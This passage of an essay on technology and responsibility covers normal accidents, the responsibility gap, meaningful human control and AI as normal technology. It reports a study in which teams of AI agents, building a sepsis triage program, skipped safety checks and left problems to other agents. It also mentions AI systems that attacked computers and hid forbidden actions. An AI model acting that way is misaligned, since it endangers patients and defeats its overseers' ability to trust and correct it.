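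The army therefore halted, a little late, when the Kaiser told it to, and advanced again when he let it. This is evidence that a commander may be able to choose only among the plans his experts have prepared, and may have to take their word for what is possible. It is much weaker evidence that a military machine can keep going against its commander's will. People can still be blamed, since Moltke had discarded the alternative and the Kaiser had had years to ask what would happen if he wanted to fight only Russia.

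### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents, however competent the people who run them. These systems have two features:

- **Interactive complexity.** The parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see.
- **Tight coupling.** Trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, and there is little slack in which to stop it.

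People can usually cope with a system that is only complex or only tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is time to sort out a mistake in room bookings. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people know which way the water will go if it fails. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine in ways that operators do not understand until it is too late. Designers cannot test every combination, since a plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three. Because parts do fail, Perrow thought that such a system would eventually have an accident.

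His main example was Three Mile Island, where the misleading light on the control panel was only one of several problems.

1. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have.
2. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed after maintenance. No water got through for eight minutes.
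3. The reactor's cooling water had nowhere to shed its heat, so the pressure rose and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck.
4. Water escaped through the open valve and the pressure fell. Emergency pumps automatically began to force more water into the reactor.
5. No instrument showed how much water covered the core. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. Steam forming elsewhere had pushed water up into this tank, so the level was high even though the reactor was losing water.
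6. Their training had taught the operators never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps. In *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that more than 800 gallons a minute were then leaving the system and only 50 were going in.
7. After more than two hours, a supervisor who had just arrived had the second valve closed. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted.

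The accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the NRC, but Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, puts the cost at $973 million. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". This is fair to the operators, who did what their training and instruments told them to do, but it does not clear the people who delayed a warning about the same problem. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers, but the warning had not gone out by March 1979.

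Calling accidents "inevitable" also means little without a rate. The world has roughly 400 power reactors. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, an accident would happen about every 25 years. If the chance were one in a million, it would happen about every 2,500 years. Perrow's argument is consistent with both rates, but only the first gives much support to his view that people should give up nuclear power.

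### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that do dangerous work but rarely have disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. In his preface, Winner thanks one of these researchers, Todd La Porte, for enabling him to continue his work on technology.

Perrow argued that the people who run dangerous systems face contradictory demands. They must improvise because the system is complex and only they can see what is going on, but they must also follow central orders exactly because the system is tightly coupled and leaves no time to recover from a local mistake. The Berkeley group found that an aircraft carrier's crew does both at different times. Rank matters in routine work, but when aircraft are landing a minute apart, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The crew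 also trains constantly, and officers praise sailors who report their own mistakes.

Perrow's defenders answer that these organisations are less tightly coupled than they look. Controllers keep aircraft miles apart, and a pilot who misses the deck can go round and try again. This answer saves Perrow's theory, but in giving it his defenders also concede that people can design slack into a dangerous system. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, examines the same features as Perrow and is more confident that engineers can manage them. After Three Mile Island, regulators and companies changed how operators train and how control rooms display information. No American power reactor has melted down since, though three melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

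If people can pay for slack, whoever decided not to bears some responsibility, though that person may be hard to identify.

### Excuses for everyone

In ordinary ethics, a driver who hits a pedestrian may have an excuse if she swerved to avoid a speeding car. Such excuses are supposed to be exceptional, but Winner thinks large organisations routinely create them. Each person sees a small part of the work, acts on someone else's instructions and cannot tell what the others will do. Winner calls the result "vast webs of extenuating circumstances", in which the idea of moral agency begins to dissolve. In the late 1960s, even a panel appointed by the American president often could not find out where in the Pentagon important decisions had been made.

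Winner's most extreme examples are two trials. Adolf Eichmann organised the trains that took millions of Jews to their deaths. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, his lawyers argued that he was a small cog in a vast system. William Calley, an American lieutenant, led soldiers who murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. His lawyers made a similar plea, and his superiors said that they could not control everything in the field. Winner remarks that people used both closeness to the deed and distance from it as excuses, which protected everyone except the victims.

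He is right that people make these excuses, but that does not make the excuses good. The court in Jerusalem rejected Eichmann's and held that responsibility generally increases with distance from the man who does the killing, because the people further away give the orders. Arendt, who reported on the trial, wrote that a court turns cogs back into human beings. At My Lai a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers and got them out. He belonged to the same army as Calley, and its complexity did not stop him from seeing what was happening. Still, the excuses worked for nearly everyone else. Calley was the only soldier convicted for the massacre, and he spent about three and a half years in confinement, mostly in his own apartment.

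Winner describes "plausible deniability", in which officials prepare an excuse in advance by arranging never to receive certain information, so that they can truthfully say they did not know. Their ignorance is a choice. A drunk driver is in much the same position, since he could not control the car when he crashed but could have chosen not to drive.

Other failures involve no bad faith. In 1966 a group of experts reported to the Pentagon that American bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. Intelligence staff had counted the bridges and railway tracks the bombs destroyed and had assessed the war in the South separately, but apparently nobody was responsible for connecting the two. The officers may have counted accurately, so the fault lay with whoever divided up the work.

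### The responsibility gap

Winner also noticed that learning machines would make blame harder to assign. Minsky had written that a programmer may not fully know what an evolving program will do, and so does not bear full responsibility or deserve full credit for it. Minsky was thinking of achievements such as winning at checkers, but Winner pointed out that the same reasoning would excuse the programmer if the program did something devastating.

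In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias turned this into a general argument, which he called the responsibility gap. One can set it out like this:

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they had control over it.
2. To control a machine, they must be able to predict what it will do and to change it.
3. The makers and users of a learning machine often can do neither, because its behaviour depends on what it learns after it leaves the factory.
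4. So nobody is to blame for the harm that results.

Suppose a hospital buys a robot trolley that learns the fastest routes. It learns that the corridor past the eye clinic is usually empty at noon, speeds up there and knocks over a patient. The programmer has never seen the hospital, the manager bought a machine that had passed its safety tests, and the nurse who loaded the trolley only pressed "deliver". Blaming the trolley would be pointless. Matthias thought people must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that their usual ideas about responsibility no longer cover every case.

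Many critics reply that somebody decided to use the machine. A woman who lets an unpredictable dog loose in a playground controls whether it is there, even if she can't control which child it bites. Premise 1 is therefore too strong, because control over an earlier decision can be enough for blame if the person could have known the risk. If the trolley's maker could easily have limited its speed near patients, the maker is to blame for not doing so, even though it had never heard of the eye clinic.

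This reply works only if using the machine was unreasonable. Suppose porters pushing ordinary trolleys injure ten patients a year and the robots injure two. A hospital that switches to robots has done nothing wrong, and the two injured patients may have nobody to blame. But that already happens without learning machines, as when a doctor prescribes the right drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction. Matthias's gap is more troubling in war. A commander who uses an unreliable weapon may be guilty of recklessness, but if the weapon kills a crowd of civilians, that charge may seem too small.

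Another reply is that the law can make someone pay without blaming anyone. The keeper of a tiger traditionally has to pay for the harm it does, however careful he was. A European directive adopted in 2024 makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of negligence. The victim still has to show that the software was defective, which may be difficult if nobody can say how a learning machine should have behaved. Damages pay for the patient's treatment, and the risk of owing them gives the maker a reason to build a safer trolley. But a rich company can treat damages as a business expense, and paying them doesn't settle who should answer for a massacre.

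### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to design systems so that the gap does not open. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The phrase includes the word "meaningful" because a soldier who has ten seconds to approve each target on a computer's list can press a button but can hardly judge what he is approving.

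In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. Liu and Xu explain that the two philosophers adapted these conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons.

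- **Tracking.** The whole system, including its human members, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. If there is a strong reason not to fire, the weapon does not fire.
- **Tracing.** People must be able to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

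Neither condition requires a person to control the system directly. Railway engineers build signals that prevent a signaller from sending two trains towards each other on one track. The equipment tracks the reason for having signals even if the signaller is half asleep, and the engineers understand how it works. A landmine fails the tracking condition because it explodes whether a child or a soldier steps on it.

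A death in Arizona shows how the conditions apply to a learning machine. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Its sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and its classification of her kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The system therefore failed to track, or respond to, an obvious reason to brake. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber.

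The driver was at fault, but so was Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one even though people are known to be bad at monitoring a machine when they almost never have to intervene. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they only partly control. A company can appear to meet the tracing condition by naming someone responsible. To actually meet it, the company has to give that person enough understanding to deserve the role and, in practice, enough time and power to perform it.

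The tracking condition also has a gap, since it depends on whose reasons count. A weapon that responded perfectly to a murderous general's reasons would be under his control, but that would not protect his victims. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised the idea as subjective. Even so, engineers can check the two conditions before anyone gets hurt, rather than only looking for the culprit afterwards.

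### Teams of AI agents

Dividing a job among several people can leave everyone assuming that somebody else will deal with a problem. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of going for help, the chance that at least one would go would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, roughly the same as with a single witness.

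*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of nine AI agents can do considerably worse than a single agent. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and their business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

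The researchers had made it impossible to meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so a safe program had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 and discharging 73 would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many sick patients to miss in order to save money.

Sometimes one agent wrote the whole program. In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder agent. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. In another task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, with a safety goal of avoiding misinformation and a business goal of attracting views. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

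| Model | Team's safety score on sepsis, compared with one agent | Team's safety score on news, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 15 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 14 points lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a developer cannot predict a team's behavior by testing a single agent.

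To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model check the agents' records for whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Coders tended to keep to their own parts, and when they saw a problem they sometimes ignored it or said that another agent should deal with it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, and the 16% could have been chance. Something else must explain most of the gap on the news task. Because the researchers observed this behaviour without controlling it, the 84% suggests a cause but doesn't prove one.

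The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers decided which teams got which remedy. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable remedy. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the team's average score by 32 points, to slightly above the single agent's. On the news task, it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

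All the agents were Claude models, and other companies' models may behave differently. The experiment also doesn't settle whether software can deserve blame. But no agent had to rebel for the results to get worse. The coders mostly did their assigned jobs, which is usually what their developers want, and a person had chosen an arrangement in which nobody was assigned to check the work as a whole. A hospital that now used such a team without a safety lead could not easily claim that nobody had foreseen the problem.

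## Whether people were in control all along

When the team of AI agents missed sick patients, a person who had decided how to divide the work was partly at fault. Many critics of autonomous technology think a search for the cause always leads to a person. Edgar Allan Poe made such a search in 1835, when he went to see a famous chess-playing automaton. As Winner recounts, Poe concluded that a man was hiding inside. He was right, but one of his reasons was bad. He thought a true machine would always win, and the automaton sometimes lost.

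### The owner of the machine

Marx not only pointed out that the factory has an owner but also explained why workers feel that the machinery itself is against them. His theory of alienated labour goes roughly like this:

1. Workers put their effort and skill into what they make.
2. In a factory the product belongs to the employer, who sells it and buys more machinery.
3. So the harder people work, the more machinery someone else owns and can use to set their hours and pace.
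4. They therefore meet their own past work as a power over them.

Marx compared this with religion, where he thought people keep less for themselves the more they attribute to God. But he believed the alien power over the worker "can only be man himself", since a product that does not belong to the worker must belong to another person.

One way to test whether people were in control is to imagine the same machine with different owners. Suppose a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth in a ten-hour day, and a new loom lets her make 20. If she owns the loom, she can go home after five hours or sell twice as much cloth. If a mill owner has it, he can keep her working ten hours at her old wage or dismiss half his weavers. She does lose control in the mill, because she cannot change his decision, but the cause is his ownership, since the loom would have allowed any of these outcomes.

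Two reforms in British textile mills give some support to the view that people were in control all along, because neither needed a new machine. Robert Owen, who ran cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, cut the working day to under eleven hours and refused to employ children under ten, and the mills still made money. In 1847 Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day.

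But even an owner may have little choice. Marx knew that competition forces manufacturers to do things they might otherwise avoid. In Winner's account, Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse went further and made the master almost redundant. On this view, an elite may have "a comfortable seat for the ride" without steering. Owen's case suggests that this is too strong. His partners limited his freedom by objecting to the cost of his reforms, so he found new partners who would accept a lower return.

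Marx's own collaborator, Friedrich Engels, raised a harder objection in an 1872 essay. He wrote that the machinery of a large factory is more despotic than small capitalists have ever been. The spinners in a cotton mill must all start when the steam engine starts, whoever owns the mill. Engels allowed that they could set the hours by vote, but everyone would then have to keep to them. So machinery takes away some freedom, but it doesn't determine who decides when the engine starts.

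Marx expected common ownership to put production under the conscious control of "freely associated men". The Soviet Union abolished private ownership of factories, but workers did not gain much control. In 1914 Lenin had described the American engineer Frederick Taylor's system of timing and prescribing workers' every movement as the enslavement of man by the machine. In 1918, with his party in power, he urged Soviet industry to study and adopt it. A Marxist can answer that the workers had merely exchanged one set of masters for another. If so, who gets the machines matters as much as taking them from their owners.

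### Captives of other people

Melman's remark that men may be captives "but only of other men" was a reply to the nuclear physicist Ralph Lapp, who had doubted that the United States could still control its arms industry. Melman thought this view was self-defeating, because people who believe that a Frankenstein weapons system controls them will not look for anyone to vote out or any budget to cut. In *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970) he argued that the people in charge were the managers of a central office that Robert McNamara had built up as defence secretary. These managers told private contractors what to make and how to run their firms.

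Melman is right that someone has to sign a weapons budget. But McNamara is also one of Winner's examples of a powerful man whose enormous technical systems could not win the Vietnam War for him. He could send half a million soldiers there, and most of them could not refuse, but he could not make North Vietnam give up. The soldiers were captives of other men, as Melman said, but those men's power over people did not give them control over the results.

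### How the bicycle got its shape

Sociologists have also challenged the idea that technology has a logic of its own by studying how particular designs won. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published what became the standard example, a study of the bicycle. They described a dispute between groups who wanted different things, rather than the steady improvement from the high-wheeled penny-farthing to the modern machine that people tend to see in hindsight.

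1. In the 1870s the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. A wheel 56 inches across covers π × 56, or about 176 inches. Makers built wheels as large as a rider's legs allowed.
2. The rider sat high up, almost over the axle, and a stone in the road could throw him over the handlebars. Athletic young men enjoyed the danger and the chance to show off. Older men thought the machine unsafe, and so did many women, who also had to ride in long skirts. Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretive flexibility": the groups disagreed about what the machine was and whether it had a fault.
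3. Makers tried different solutions for different customers. They built tricycles, high-wheelers with the saddle further back, and one with the small wheel in front. In 1879 Harry Lawson patented a low bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel. If the chain turns the wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a 28-inch wheel goes as far as a 56-inch one. Lawson's machine sold badly.
4. In 1888 John Boyd Dunlop made an air-filled tyre to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and thought the tyre ugly, and spectators laughed when it first appeared on a track. Then riders who used it began to win. The racers wanted it too, as a solution to a different problem, speed.
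5. By about 1898 nearly everyone agreed that a bicycle had two low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker call this agreement "closure". It came nineteen years after Lawson's patent.

The case shows that a racer and a woman in a long skirt wanted different things from a bicycle, so engineers did not simply discover the best one. But the racers found out that air tyres were faster by using them, and the result ended an argument that might otherwise have lasted much longer. People made every decision in the story, yet no group controlled the outcome. Lawson had a good design and could not sell it, and the young men who loved the high-wheeler lost it.

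In his 1993 essay *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, Winner objected that this kind of history covers groups who had some influence on a design but leaves out those who had no say and had to live with the result. It also stops once the design is settled, which is when most of the consequences begin.

The air tyre illustrates both complaints. It created a huge demand for rubber in the 1890s. In the Congo, then the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, the king's agents and soldiers took villagers hostage until their relatives brought in enough wild rubber, and shot or mutilated many who failed. Pinch and Bijker wanted historians to include every group for whom a machine had a meaning, even people who hated cyclists. But that rule could miss the Congolese villagers, who might never have seen a bicycle. A historian could find them only by following the tyre's consequences,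 as Winner recommended.

Armed men enforced Leopold's rubber quotas on his behalf, though from a distance the demand for rubber might look like a runaway force. Melman's description fits the villagers who had to meet those quotas. Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908, after an international campaign.

### Speer's excuse

Speer wrote in his memoirs that the Nazis' crimes were so extensive partly because Hitler was the first person able to use technology to multiply crime. At Nuremberg he had argued that the telephone, the teleprinter and radio carried a dictator's orders straight to the lowest ranks, who obeyed without question.

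The Nazis could not have deported millions of people so quickly without railways. But whoever commands a technology that multiplies crimes also bears more responsibility for them. Speer ran a ministry that relied on millions of forced labourers, and the court sentenced him to twenty years in prison largely for that.

The historian Geoffrey Barraclough, whom Winner cites, also disputed the facts. He thought that primitivism, not modernity, set the Nazis apart. German units and their helpers needed no advanced equipment to shoot well over a million Jews at close range, often beside pits. In 1994 killers in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes, though radio broadcasts urged the killers on.

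Speer's own conduct is also evidence against him. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's factories, bridges and power stations. Speer later exaggerated his part in stopping this, but he did persuade many officials and officers to ignore the order. Even with the telephone, Speer could disobey when he cared enough about what an order would destroy, in this case German industry.

### Whether warnings about AI serve its makers

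Some critics see a similar excuse in warnings that AI may escape its makers' control. Rehak argues that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the companies and public authorities that program, buy and use them for their own purposes. When a system fails to serve those purposes, he says, its makers and operators modify it, as they would any tool.

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that AI ought to be called "super intelligence". The same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that the hype and the panic both depend on metaphors of independent, superhuman minds, and that these metaphors misdirect public concern and derail attempts to make law.

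A company can benefit from warning people about its own technology. The warning advertises the product by implying that it is powerful, and it may persuade legislators that only the companies know enough to be trusted with it. It can also make the company's own decisions look inevitable. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024), who runs Anthropic and expects AI to do enormous good, explained why he still talked so much about risks. One reason was that he did not want to sound like a propagandist. Another was that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because powerful market forces drive it, whereas people can still change the risks.

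But Anthropic is one of those market forces, along with its investors and customers. Amodei may be right that one company could not stop the others by withdrawing, but a law could bind them all. So development is inevitable only if governments do not act, and assuming they won't is convenient for a company that wants to continue.

Technology's enthusiasts also make it sound inevitable. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman calls for strong measures to contain AI. Yet according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), his book treats "technology" as a single thing with its own fate. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes the investor Marc Andreessen as presenting technology as a self-reinforcing engine of moral and material progress. It contrasts him with the Distributed AI Research Institute, which regards technology as political and holds that people may reasonably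 decide not to build something.

None of this shows that the warnings are false. People who sell fire extinguishers profit from fear of fire, but the danger is real. Coxon lost his job because of his warning, and the ban on superintelligence that some campaigners want would ruin the companies' plans. It helps to consider what the person giving a warning wants people to do, because a company that asks for outside inspectors with the power to stop it has less to gain than one that asks for money and trust.

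Rehak's view that makers simply modify a faulty tool also seems too optimistic, since Lindsey reported that AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to hide forbidden actions. A company can be responsible for releasing such a system and still be unable to control it afterwards. People who want to hold the company to account therefore don't need to deny that its product is dangerous.

### AI as normal technology

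*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the most developed case that people can stay in control of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare it with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They mean that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor scientific breakthroughs. Their argument runs as follows:

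1. A new AI method changes little until someone turns it into a product, organisations adopt the product, and working practices and laws adapt to it.
2. Each stage has its own speed limit. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though everybody knows that this is costly.
3. So the largest effects will take decades, and people can change course at every stage.
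4. So no advance in the laboratory will, by itself, take control away from them.

In *AGI is not a milestone* they add that fears of catastrophe often confuse capability with power. A system may be very good at planning a bank robbery but have no access to a bank. They went further in September 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they wrote that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that such control does not seem particularly hard to achieve.

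Rapid progress in AI does not refute them, because they predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept rising quickly. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel supports them on one point, finding that people are adopting generative AI in a thoroughly ordinary way.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) replies that the only real disagreement is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. A company can pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train a model on the recordings. Theahura's argument leaves out the barriers to adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would remain however capable the models became. But theahura includes managing other AIs among the things a model could learn. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, and if AI can do that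 work too, employers will have a reason to give it to AI.

The best counterargument to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues published three months earlier. They accept that people will make the decisions, but they expect competition to punish firms that keep people in charge. The winners can then spend their profits on influencing the laws that were supposed to restrain them. This process doesn't require a sudden leap and could take decades, so a slow pace would not prevent it.

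Jedlička borrows an image from the military historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people face a series of such decisions and can stop at any of them, but Kulveit and colleagues think anyone who stops gets pushed aside by those who continue. Whether everyone can agree to stop together is a political question, and knowing how many decisions there are doesn't answer it.

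The two sides have moved a little closer on what would settle the matter. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI rapidly surpasses people, wrote one of the first long replies. He thought the main question was whether AI could improve itself faster and faster. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in 2025 that this hardly mattered, because a better design cannot remove barriers outside the machine. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave accelerating self-improvement as an example of one. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but he had named a condition under which he would be wrong, and his opponents can now look for it.

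Narayanan still holds the central claim. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk asked him what was normal about a change as large as electricity. He replied that people should take it seriously, and that they have a lot of collective agency in deciding how AI changes their work and politics. That is true of people who can act together, but the weavers had to wait for Parliament.

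### Remedies

If owners or officials hold the power, the remedy is to replace them or limit what they can do, as Marx and Melman proposed in different ways. Feenberg thinks this leaves out the design of the technology itself, which may still favour the people who first commissioned it. He wants users and others affected by a design to have a say in it.

One of his examples is the American trials of AIDS drugs in the late 1980s, which often gave some patients a placebo and forbade all of them to take other treatments. Researchers said that sound science required this. Patients who expected to die before the results came out learned the statistics, protested and eventually won seats on the committees that planned the trials. The rules became less strict, and more people outside the trials got experimental drugs. Some of what the researchers had called technically necessary turned out to be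 negotiable. But the patients lived in the same country as the researchers and were extremely well organised. Democratic design would have done little for the villagers who collected rubber for Leopold.

Winner distinguished two ways of bringing politics to bear on technology. The first treats technology as something that needs legislation. Experts predict the risks, economists estimate the costs, and politicians decide who should bear them. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals mostly belong here. Winner did not object to such laws, but he thought they came too late because of the second view, that technology already *is* legislation. For example, drivers can ignore a speed limit, but a speed bump forces even ambulances to slow down, and perhaps only a highway engineer ever considered it. Winner compared modern citizens to American founders who slept through the convention of 1787 and woke to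 find they had a constitution.

On this view, a town should debate a new system as it would a new law, before anyone installs it. Winner suggested that, other things being equal, people in such debates should prefer the technology that makes them less dependent on it. The weakness of this test is that people can depend on something because it is good, as they do on clean tap water. The test is more useful for choosing between two water systems than for deciding whether to have one.

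Debate does not help much if nobody knows what already depends on a system. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that people can tear technology down and modify it at will. Winner called this "almost pure fantasy", because people keep adding to their systems and seldom take anything apart. He proposed that groups do without cars or telephones for a time to learn what depended on them, and he called this "epistemological Luddism". He said the original Luddites had asked whether a machine improved the product and whether it improved the work. A school or company could similarly unplug one important link, expect some confusion, and record who could no longer do what. Winner ruled out sledgehammers and anything that endangered life or safety.

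A strike on the London Underground in February 2014 was an accidental experiment of this kind. It closed many stations for two days, so commuters had to find other routes. Economists who studied their travel card records found that about one in twenty kept to a new route afterwards. They had been travelling the same way every day without knowing of a better one.

Winner's weakest suggestion is that the best experiments might consist of not repairing systems as they break down. If a city stops repairing its buses, people without cars lose their jobs, and drivers learn very little from it. Someone also has to decide which system to let fail, and the people who suffer most are likely to have the least say.

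A planned interruption is safer, and it suits AI fairly well. A hospital that uses AI agents to schedule operations could have its staff schedule without them for one week a year. If the staff manage, the hospital can switch the agents off whenever it needs to. If the staff get slower every year, the managers will find out while some of the staff still remember how to do the job.
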